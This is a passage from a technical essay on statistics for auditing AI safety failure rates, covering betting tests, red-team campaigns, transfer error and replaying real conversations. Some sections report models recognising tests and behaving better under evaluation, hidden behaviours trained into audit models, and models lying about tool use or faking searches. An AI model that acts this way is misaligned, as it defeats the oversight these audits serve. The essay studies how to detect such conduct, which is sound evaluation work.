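- a safe transcript multiplies the total by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.00505;
- a failure multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, or 0.5.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the auditor loses on average. With no failures, reaching 20 takes 595 safe transcripts (ln 20 / ln 1.00505 ≈ 594.6). A fixed plan that allows no failures needs 299.

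The fixed plan also amounts to betting everything on a failure rate of zero. Each safe transcript multiplies the total by 1/0.99, and a single failure reduces it to zero.

| Rate the auditor bets on | Safe transcripts needed if none fail | Extra safe transcripts needed per failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 595 | about 138 |
| 0.1% | 332 | about 254 |
| 0% | 299 | the bet is lost |

The extra 296 transcripts allow testing to continue after a failure. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail the 299-transcript plan 78% of the time, but it would eventually pass the 0.5% bet, after about 1,940 transcripts on average. An assistant with a rate of 0.1% would fail the 299-transcript plan 26% of the time, but would pass the same bet after about 690 transcripts on average.

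The auditor has to choose the bet before seeing the results. Switching from the bottom row to the top row after a failure brings back the problem of repeated checks. An auditor who chose the 0.5% bet and saw 595 clean transcripts gets a 1% bound, for a bound-equivalent sample size of about 299.

This method also works when the auditor moves effort between categories. Each category has its own running total, which changes only when the auditor tests that category. The decision to test it can depend on anything that has already happened, as long as each transcript is then a random draw from the category.

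Betting tests tend to be cautious. In the simulation with 100 checks, they gave false positives about 2% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) found a similar pattern in a synthetic test of language-model evaluation. Intervals based on e-processes missed the true value 2% to 3% of the time, while those from an earlier adaptive method missed it 16.1% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

### Searching for a weak group

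*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses these bets to look for groups of requests that a system handles badly. At each step the auditor picks a group based on past results, draws a request from it at random, grades the response and updates the bet. The procedure tests two hypotheses.

The *model's null* is that the system meets a stated standard in every group above a minimum size, such as 5% of all requests. Rejecting it means a weak group exists. The *auditor's null* is that this auditor, using a given search method, will find a weak group within a set number of tests and test only weak groups after that. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

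Very few transcripts can be enough to reject the hypothesis that every group meets the standard. Suppose the standard is a failure rate of at most 1%, and the auditor bets that the chosen groups fail 10% of the time. Each failure multiplies the total by ten, and each safe transcript reduces it by about 9%. Two failures in the first 18 transcripts are enough to reject the hypothesis.

Passing takes much longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can do better than chance before the search budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a weak group. The auditor waits until then to start betting that the groups under test meet the standard. With a limit of 1% and a bet on 0.5%, the betting again takes at least 595 safe transcripts.

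The first experiment simulated a system's right and wrong answers to 448 science questions. The standard was 85% accuracy, and in the worst version the system got only 25% to 40% of chemistry questions right. Each setting had 100 runs of up to 250 questions. Auditors that used earlier answers to choose the next questions found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed plan. An auditor that knew the weak group from the start could prove the weakness in 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a weak group when there was none.

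The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Across 81 notes and 28 kinds of information, the system agreed with human experts 88% of the time, but agreement on individual kinds ranged from 58% to 100%. Eleven kinds fell below the 83% standard. The adaptive auditor had no advance information about which kinds these were, but it learned to sample them more often. The correlation between how often it sampled a kind and the system's accuracy on that kind was −0.84.

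An auditor that concentrates on the weak kinds of request will see an error rate far above the system's average. Zhou and colleagues state that adaptive search for difficult cases cannot support conclusions about average performance, either overall or within a subgroup. In their first experiment, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that did have a weak group. Those passes were formally correct because the auditors had not found the group, but a reader could easily take them as proof that the system was sound. The two hypotheses become exact opposites only for an auditor who is certain to find any weak group eventually, and only as the search budget grows without limit.

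### Adaptive sampling with recorded probabilities

An auditor can estimate an average rate from adaptive sampling if chance still plays a part in each selection and the auditor records the probabilities. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, do this for a set of 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, some of which have the wrong species label. Their method has four steps:

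1. Before each check, set a probability of choosing each group of records and predict the group's error rate. Every group with unchecked records must have some chance of selection.
2. Choose a group using those probabilities, then draw one of its unchecked records at random for an expert to check.
3. Subtract the predicted error rate from the outcome, multiply by the group's share of the records divided by its selection probability, and add the result to the predicted overall rate.
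4. Use the result to bet against every possible value of the true rate, and keep the values that the bets have not excluded.

For an AI audit, the records could be 10,000 logged requests, of which a classifier has flagged 1,000 as risky. Suppose the auditor predicts a failure rate of 5% for flagged requests and zero for the rest, or 0.5% overall, and gives each group a 50% chance of selection. The possible values from step 3 are:

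| Request drawn | If it fails | If it is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 0.005 + (0.1/0.5) × 0.95 = 0.195 | 0.005 − (0.1/0.5) × 0.05 = −0.005 |
| Not flagged | 0.005 + (0.9/0.5) × 1 = 1.805 | 0.005 |

Individual values can be negative or above one, but they are correct on average. If the true failure rates are 4% and 0.1%, the values average 0.0049, which is the true overall rate of 0.49%. If the auditor responds to the next results by giving flagged requests an 80% chance of selection, the individual values change but their average stays the same. As with Pinterest's risk score, a poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

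The intervals from step 4 form a confidence sequence. With the stated probability, every interval contains the true rate, so the auditor can stop after any of them. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, the method needed a median of 603 expert checks. With purely random sampling, the same intervals needed 814, and an older kind of confidence sequence needed 4,021.

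A margin of 2 points is far too wide for most safety rates, and narrowing it would take many more checks. The intervals also apply only to the logged requests. *CELEUS* extends them to future requests by widening them by an amount that depends on the size of the log. With 100,000 logged requests and the paper's settings, this adds about 0.47 percentage points on each side, which is as large as many failure rates. The added width does not shrink when failures are rare, so a method designed for rare failures could probably do better.

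The correction fails if the auditor follows a fixed rule such as "always test the category with the most failures". The other categories then have no chance of selection at that step, so standard corrections based on selection probabilities no longer apply, as Wang and colleagues point out. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) sets a similar condition for its approximate intervals and also requires known probabilities. *CELEUS* found that leaving out the weights, even when the probabilities exist, biased the estimated error rate by 1 to 2 percentage points in three benchmarks.

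### Six campaigns, not 900 tests

A tester who writes their own attacks has no selection probability to record. Kaur argues that the whole campaign then counts as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on the one before. An independent repetition means starting again with a different tester or random seed and carrying nothing over from the earlier campaign. According to Kaur, evaluators are most likely to misuse this kind of calculation in their own favour by counting single attempts as trials.

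The 900 agent transcripts in the invented audit therefore count as six trials, one for each campaign. No attack succeeded in any of them, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%.

The auditor should leave the failure rate per request blank. Dividing 39% by the 150 attempts in each campaign gives 0.26%, but that number has no clear meaning because the attempts differed from one another and were not drawn from ordinary use.

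The 39% also depends on what counts as a campaign of the same kind. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared automated attackers given different instructions and found that the instructions changed both the attacks and the harms discovered. If all six campaigns used the same instructions, the bound covers only campaigns with those instructions. It also covers only campaigns of about the same length, since a longer one has more chances to succeed.

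### How well a campaign separates safe from unsafe models

Counting campaigns has an obvious weakness. Six careless attempts by a beginner and six long campaigns by an expert both give 39%, although the expert's failure is much better evidence of safety. Kaur proposes to value a campaign by how well it separates unsafe models from safe ones. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by

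(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign multiplies the odds by nine. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would be needed to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requests and a rate of 1 in 2,000. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign also depends on how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models. If that rate is 85% and q₁ is still 0.9, five failed campaigns together multiply the odds by only 7.6. If both rates are 90%, a failed campaign gives no evidence about which kind of model the tester faced.

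Measuring q₁ requires a control, a model known to have the fault. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by training one of 14 hidden behaviours into each. An automated investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Identifying a hidden behaviour is a different task from provoking a harmful action, but these are among the few measured success rates for whole investigations.

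Suppose each of the six agent campaigns had a 35.5% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and no chance against an acceptable one. Six failures would then multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by about 14. If the chance of success against an unsafe model were 58.0%, six failures would multiply those odds by about 180.

Both figures are too optimistic, because they assume that every unsafe model is equally easy to catch. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. In the extreme case, the investigator would always catch 35.5% of unsafe models and never catch the rest. One failed campaign would then multiply the odds by 1.55, and further failures would leave them unchanged. Repeating a campaign therefore adds little evidence against the kinds of fault it tends to miss, so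 the control models need to include the faults the auditor is worried about.

Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests assuming the highest plausible value, which gives a cautious figure for the evidence. A control can also be misleading if the model under test recognises the test and behaves better than usual. The campaign would then be less likely to succeed against that model than against the control, so its failure would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

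## Judge evidence that was not drawn from real requests

People wrote the 120 medication scenarios in the invented audit, so the scenarios have no known selection probabilities, and weighting cannot make their mix match the questions users send. The assistant may also fail more or less often on these scenarios than on real questions. Transfer error is the difference between the failure rate in the audited material and the rate in the target population. More scenarios by the same writers would not reduce it.

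Without an assumption about the size of that error, a clean audit puts no limit on the failure rate in real use. Kaur proves this with a hypothetical system that fails only on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real traffic. As a milder example, suppose 5% of real medication questions contain a misspelt drug name, none of the scenarios does, and the assistant fails half of those questions. The real failure rate is then at least 2.5%, yet all 1,200 transcripts could be clean. Any claim about real use therefore needs a linking assumption, which limits how far the failure rate in real use can differ from the rate in the audit.

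### The distance between benchmarks and ordinary chat

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison used two measures of similarity, one based on shared words and the other on a neural network's numerical representation of each text. By both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055). The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the queries, so passing both does not show that a system is safe on the requests in between.

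These figures do not measure transfer error, because two requests can share few words and still have the same failure rate. Part of the gap may also reflect the variety of ordinary chat, in which two random queries often have little in common. Finally, the queries represent ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attacks. The benchmarks could be close to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

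### When only the mix of requests differs

The transfer error has a simple limit if each type of request has the same failure rate in the audit as in real use, and only the proportions differ. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves that the error is then at most

(distance between the two mixes) × (highest failure rate of any type − lowest),

where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in share.

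The medication transcripts are 70% adult doses, 20% child doses and 10% overdoses. If real questions were 60%, 20% and 20%, the distance between the two mixes would be 0.10. Even if the 120 clean overdose transcripts were independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. If no type fails more often than that, the difference in mix could change the overall failure rate by up to 0.25 percentage points. That is as large as the upper bound on the failure rate from all 1,200 transcripts if they were independent.

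The limit is much looser when the audit leaves out some requests entirely. If those requests make up 3% of real questions, they alone could add three percentage points to the limit.

A developer who chooses the mix also has a reason to choose a favourable one. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight types of request that failed between 1% and 12% of the time. To pass, a system had to show with 400 test requests that its overall failure rate was below 5%. In the 421 deployments where the true rate was above 5%, tests with the real mix wrongly passed the system 0.2% of the time. When the developer shifted the mix towards the easier types, the tests wrongly passed it 45.7% of the time. The auditor should therefore take the mix from traffic records where possible, rather than from the developer's description.

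### Meng's effective sample size

Some audits use real requests that users have volunteered, such as conversations from people who agreed to share their data. These are part of the target population, but they are not a random part. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average from such a sample:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

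Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Meng's ρ is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the outcome. It is unrelated to the intra-cluster correlation, which is also written ρ.

To turn the error into an effective sample size, square it and set it equal to σ²/n, the variance of an average from n random draws. The σ² cancels, which leaves

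n_eff ≈ [f/(1 − f)] / ρ².

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls in the final weeks might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. Data from a large online survey suggested a correlation ρ of about −0.005 between answering a poll and planning to vote for Donald Trump. The formula gives (0.01/0.99)/0.005² ≈ 404, so the 2.3 million answers were about as informative as 400 from a random sample.

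The size of the bias explains this. In an exactly tied race, a correlation of −0.005 would put Trump's share of the answers at 47.5%, an error of 2.5 percentage points. That equals the standard error of a random sample of 400. The conventional margin of error for 2.3 million answers would be about 0.06 points, far smaller than the actual error.

For a fixed ρ, the effective sample size depends on the fraction sampled, not on the number of answers. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people that reached roughly the same tiny fraction of voters in each state. The 4,222 answers from Texas were worth 19 randomly sampled ones, and the 85 from Vermont were worth 12. These figures somewhat exaggerate the selection bias because they include respondents who did not vote.

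Effective sample size also depends on the question. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) criticised two Covid surveys with about 250,000 and 75,000 responses a week. In reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021) argued that Meng's framework leaves out other kinds of survey error and is a poor guide to whether a survey can track trends. It estimated the effective size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week for deciding where to send resources. A biased audit might likewise be useful for comparing two versions of an assistant if the bias affects both equally, even when both measured failure rates are wrong.

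ρ cannot be calculated from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on those left out. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, stress that estimating it takes outside information or modelling assumptions. They also distinguish Meng's measure from Kish's effective sample size, which reflects unequal weights but not the selection bias that remains after weighting. Pollsters can calculate ρ once the votes are counted, and an auditor needs a similar comparison with real traffic.

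### Why Meng's formula fails for rare failures

Suppose an assistant fails once in 1,000 requests, and an audit never records a failure, perhaps because its grader labels everything safe. The audit always estimates a failure rate of zero, so its squared error is 0.001², or 0.000001. The estimate from a random sample of n transcripts has a variance of 0.001 × 0.999/n, which equals that squared error when n is 999. Putting the most negative possible ρ into Meng's formula gives the same effective sample size, whatever fraction of requests the audit covers.

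The audit contains no evidence, yet the formula gives it an effective sample size of 999 random transcripts. For an assistant that fails once in 10,000 requests, the figure would be 9,999. An auditor who treated the 999 as a real sample size would use the rule of three to get an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

Meng's formula, like the logistic n* at low failure rates, measures error in percentage points, and on that scale an estimate of zero is always close to a small true rate. The formula suits elections, where vote shares are near 50%. For rare failures, an auditor needs to measure error as a ratio, so that an estimate of 1 in 10,000 counts as ten times too low when the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

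### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is the most thorough published attempt to measure transfer error for AI failure rates. This is the method, described earlier, in which Williams and colleagues have a new model write the next reply at randomly chosen points in real conversations with its predecessor. They then take three further steps:

1. Search the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
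2. Grade every reply in each category with a fixed set of instructions, and use the failure rate as the forecast.
3. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of failure, from hateful replies to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real failure rates, although it had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for two earlier models were retrospective.

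The method correctly predicted whether a category's failure rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had previously caused failures, was right in seven (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where those prompts produced no failures from any of the models, so the test predicted no change. Including smaller changes narrows the gap to 20 correct predictions for the method and 16 for the existing test, out of 27 cases.

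Predicting the size of a rate was harder. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies of all kinds.

| Category | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | Real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
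| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but overall it did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the planned statistical test did not support an advantage (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed between the two models, which made that assumption hard to beat. Among the 11 categories where the real rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay was more accurate in eight.

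The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the fake browser searches that first appeared in GPT-5.1. It was 21 times too low, while the previous model's rate was only about three times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all 20 categories. Based on the published rates, nine forecasts were wrong by more than 1.5-fold, and all nine were too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety claim.

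### Where the errors came from

A replay can misestimate a new model's failure rates because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that any difference from its real failure rates would come mainly from the replay conditions. They compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay on the previous model's conversations, which showed the effect of the change in what users asked.

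Most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking, came from the replay conditions. With perfect replay conditions, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since fixed it. But the 2.5-fold figure comes from only one release, with a few months between the old and new conversations. A major new feature could change what users ask much more than those few months did.

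Agents present a further problem because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other tools that change over time. Letting an unreleased agent use the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. To test realism, they showed another model pairs of real and simulated sessions. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulation was basic. That rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and past tool results. GPT-5.4's failure rates in these simulations were also close to its real ones.

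Replay cannot find failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors usually cannot get a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT. The average error across three models was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Even comparisons between two models were only moderately reliable. The WildChat results correctly predicted which model would fail less often in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

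Individual predictions can be much further off than the average error suggests. In a related analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The much larger errors in the categories that concern agents are not surprising, because around two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. There were exceptions, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which WildChat conversations produced at close to its real rate.

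Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat. The ranking agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. But neither ranking was checked against the other companies' real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect general model quality, so the agreement is not strong evidence that either measures serious failures in real use.

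### A ceiling on the value of replayed transcripts

None of these papers converts forecast errors into a sample size. The calculation below is new and rough, but it shows why millions of replayed transcripts can provide only as much evidence as a few thousand real ones.

If n independent transcripts have a true failure rate p, the expected number of failures is np. When failures are rare, the variance of the natural logarithm of the estimated rate is about 1/(np). Let s be the typical size of the transfer error on the same scale, or more precisely its standard deviation. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

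Var(ln p̂) ≈ 1/(np) + s².

A random sample of n_eff real transcripts would have a variance of 1/(n_eff × p). Setting the two equal gives

n_eff ≈ n / (1 + nps²).

As n grows, the expected number of failures in the equivalent random sample, n_eff × p, approaches 1/s² but never exceeds it. For a typical twofold error, s is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the limit is about two failures. The last column of the table gives this limit as a number of transcripts for a failure rate of 10 per 100,000.

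| Typical error | s | Most it can be worth, in observed failures | In random real transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 6.1 | 61,000 |
| 2-fold | 0.69 | 2.1 | 21,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.8 | 8,300 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 0.2 | 1,900 |

With a twofold error, 100,000 replayed transcripts are worth about 17,000 random ones, and a million are worth about 20,000. Small audits lose much less because most of their error is sampling error. At the same failure rate, 1,000 replayed transcripts are worth about 950 random ones.

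Judging by the published forecasts for GPT-5.4, 0.69 is a reasonable value of s for replay. The root-mean-square error on the log scale was 0.87 across the 20 categories, or 0.56 without calculator hacking. Using these values for s gives a ceiling of about one to three failures. Sampling error makes them slightly too large, but the formula also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally likely, and the large errors were all underestimates. For WildChat, if the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the factor of 11 implies an s of about 1.2 and a ceiling of less than one failure.

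Deliberately difficult prompts did even worse. Williams and colleagues used results from three earlier models to convert failure rates on those prompts into forecasts of real rates. In the nine categories where they could do this for GPT-5.4, s was roughly 1.6, compared with about 0.5 for replay in the same categories.

Auditors should state the ceiling in failures as well as transcripts, because a larger number of transcripts can sound like stronger evidence without giving better relative precision. At one failure per 100,000, for example, the same two failures correspond to about 210,000 transcripts, but the relative precision is unchanged. The formula does not apply directly to an audit with no failures, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

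### Transfer error in the invented audit

The medication transcripts provide as much evidence as about 429 independent ones if the intra-cluster correlation is 0.2, or 120 in the worst case. That evidence is about questions like those the writers produced. Nobody has measured how the assistant's failure rate on such questions compares with its rate on real ones. We cannot estimate s from the replay studies, because they started from real conversations.

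The auditor could estimate the transfer error using the earlier version of the assistant, which failed 2% of the same written tests. Suppose the auditor grades 1,000 random medication requests that real users sent to that version and finds 40 failures, or 4%. The written tests would then have understated that version's real failure rate by about half. One comparison is not enough to show how much the error varies between versions, but it is better than assuming there is no error. Until the auditor makes this comparison, the report should describe the 429 as evidence about written questions only.

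The self-harm transcripts are a random sample from real traffic, so they avoid this problem, except that they leave out requests the sorter missed and don't reflect any later change in use.

### Models that recognise tests

A test with the right questions can still mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It appeared to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Being able to recognise a test does not prove that a model acts on it, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 26.8% of the time in tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

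Suppose a model fails a fraction p of real requests, recognises a share d of test requests as tests, and fails those a fraction ε less often. Its measured failure rate is then p(1 − dε). deVadoss calculates how often an audit of 400 transcripts with a 5% limit would wrongly pass a system that fails 6% of real requests. If the system recognises no tests, it passes 0.2% of the time. If it fails recognised tests 60% less often, it passes 8.7% of the time when it recognises half of the tests and 74.3% of the time when it recognises all of them. In that last case the measured rate averages 2.4%, so a larger audit would be even more likely to pass it.

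deVadoss proposes a sealed audit to prevent this. Before any requests arrive, the auditor secretly chooses at random which ones to grade and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the choice without revealing it. The system then handles every request as normal, and the auditor grades the chosen ones afterwards. Since they are real requests, the system has no way to tell them apart, provided that it cannot detect the grading either. But a sealed audit can start only after release, when any failure it finds has already reached a user.

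## Decide how much evidence similar categories may lend

The 60 clean self-harm transcripts in the invented audit are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.9%. If the auditor cannot collect more, results from similar categories may help. An assistant that fails about 1% of requests in most sensitive categories probably doesn't fail 30% of self-harm requests. Partial pooling uses this kind of information by estimating each category's rate from both its own data and the other categories' data. The weight given to each depends partly on the data.

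### A weighted average

Suppose that the true failure rates of similar categories vary around a known average μ with variance τ². Within a category, a single outcome has variance σ², which is p(1 − p) for a failure rate of p. The auditor then has two estimates of the self-harm rate. The failure rate in the category's own n transcripts has variance σ²/n if they are independent. The overall average μ is also an estimate, and its error has variance τ². The most precise combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, and the inverses add:

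1/Var = n/σ² + 1/τ².

For n_eff independent transcripts from the category itself, 1/Var would be n_eff/σ². Setting the two equal and multiplying by σ² gives

n_eff = n + σ²/τ².

The other categories therefore add evidence equivalent to σ²/τ² transcripts. If failure rates are near 1%, σ² is about 0.0099. The table shows the result for the 60 clean self-harm transcripts.

| τ, in percentage points | Transcripts lent | Total | Weight on the category's own data | Estimated failure rate |
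| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 85 | 71% | 0.29% |
| 1 | 99 | 159 | 38% | 0.62% |
| 0.5 | 396 | 456 | 13% | 0.87% |

Statisticians call σ²/τ² a prior effective sample size because it measures how much the auditor knew before looking at the category's own data. At an average failure rate of 1%, the 99 borrowed transcripts represent about one failure and the 396 about four, so the total of 456 is weaker evidence of safety than 456 transcripts without a failure would be.

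Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, propose a test for any such count: after N new observations, the expected total should equal the prior count plus N. The formula above passes, but they show that earlier methods fail for some priors, including ones with heavy tails, and can give surprisingly different counts. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) reports that one common method, which matches the prior's mean and variance to a standard distribution, tends to give low counts. An auditor who reports borrowed evidence should therefore name the method used to count it.

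### How far categories differ

Halving τ quadruples the number of transcripts lent, but auditors can rarely estimate τ well. Suppose an auditor knew the exact failure rates of five categories, and their standard deviation was one percentage point. If such rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for τ would still run from 0.6 to 2.9 points. The other categories could lend 276 transcripts at the low end of that interval and only 12 at the high end.

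In practice the auditor has only estimated rates, which differ by chance even if the true rates are identical. With 200 transcripts per category and a failure rate of 1% everywhere, sampling error alone gives the estimated rates a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A true τ of 0.5 points would raise that only to about 0.86. The auditor usually estimates τ² by subtracting the variance that sampling error explains from the observed variance between categories, and replacing a negative result with zero. With five such categories and a true τ of 0.5, the estimate would be zero in roughly four audits out of ten, which would imply that all the categories have the same true failure rate and the auditor can pool them completely.

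The invented audit found no failures in any category, so σ² and τ² both come out as zero and the number lent is 0/0, which is undefined. The auditor has to estimate τ from other data, such as results from earlier versions of the assistant.

The formula also assumes that the auditor knows μ. If medication is the only other category, the auditor has to use its measured rate instead. This adds error, because two categories differ from each other more than either differs from the average. The variance of the error becomes 2τ² + σ²/429, where 429 is the effective sample size for medication at an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2. The medication transcripts lend an effective sample size of about 44 instead of 99 at τ = 1 point, and about 135 instead of 396 at τ = 0.5. They cannot lend more than 429, however small τ is. These figures also leave out the transfer error between written scenarios and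 real requests.

Before calculating anything, the auditor needs a reason to think the categories belong together. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) defends borrowing evidence between groups when the data have a real group structure, as with pupils in different schools or patients in different hospitals. Medication and self-harm questions in the same chat product may qualify, but the agent campaigns do not, because they have no failure rate per request to pool with the other categories.

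### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the category rates together with their average and spread. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. The model treats the number of correct answers in each domain as a binomial count. It assumes that the log odds of success in each domain follow a bell curve, whose centre and width it also estimates, and it produces a range of plausible values for every domain. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

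In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model estimated success rates of 47% and 84%, close to the raw rates. The prior for the spread between domains was narrow, with most of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the thousands of answers outweighed it.

The same prior would be very strong in a safety audit. A spread of s on the log-odds scale corresponds to a τ of about s × p(1 − p), so similar categories lend about 1/(s² × p(1 − p)) transcripts. At a failure rate of 1%, a spread of 0.1 would lend about 10,000 transcripts if μ were known, too many for 60 clean transcripts to override. The prior for the overall average is also centred on 50%, which makes a rate of 1% very unlikely before any data are seen. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what the priors imply before fitting the model, and an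 auditor of rare failures would need to choose different priors.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with three simpler ones. On a test of agents, the approach's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate that depended mostly on its prior would also be stable.

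The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has recommended related statistical models. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from February 2026, describes fitting them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. They gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data. NIST asks evaluators to disclose these assumptions and notes that the statistical models offer some ways to check them.

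### Small-area estimation

Official statisticians have long had the same problem with places. A national survey may reach only a few dozen households in one county, too few for a reliable poverty rate. Small-area estimation combines the county's survey result with a prediction from data available for every county, such as tax or census records. The standard Fay–Herriot model uses the same kind of weighted average as above, but τ² is now the variance between counties that the prediction doesn't explain.

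Good predictors therefore increase the number of transcripts that similar categories lend. If a known property of the categories explained three-quarters of the variance between them, τ would fall from one point to half a point, and the number lent would rise from 99 to 396. Thomassen and colleagues calculate their regression-based effective sample size as if the regression were exactly right, which amounts to setting the remaining variance to zero.

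In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of borrowing evidence between groups, using hospital data. They built a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital, then measured its performance in 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and compared the estimates from these samples with the values from all 73,988 admissions. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients in a sample.

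Three methods that pull each group's estimate towards the others were substantially more accurate than separate estimates, especially in small groups. Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to compute intervals for two of these methods. For the third, their own regression method, the intervals were up to 20% narrower than those from separate estimates and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take 56% more data, a much smaller gain than the hundreds of transcripts in the earlier table. An older Bayesian method gave the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true value far too often.

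### Similar wording

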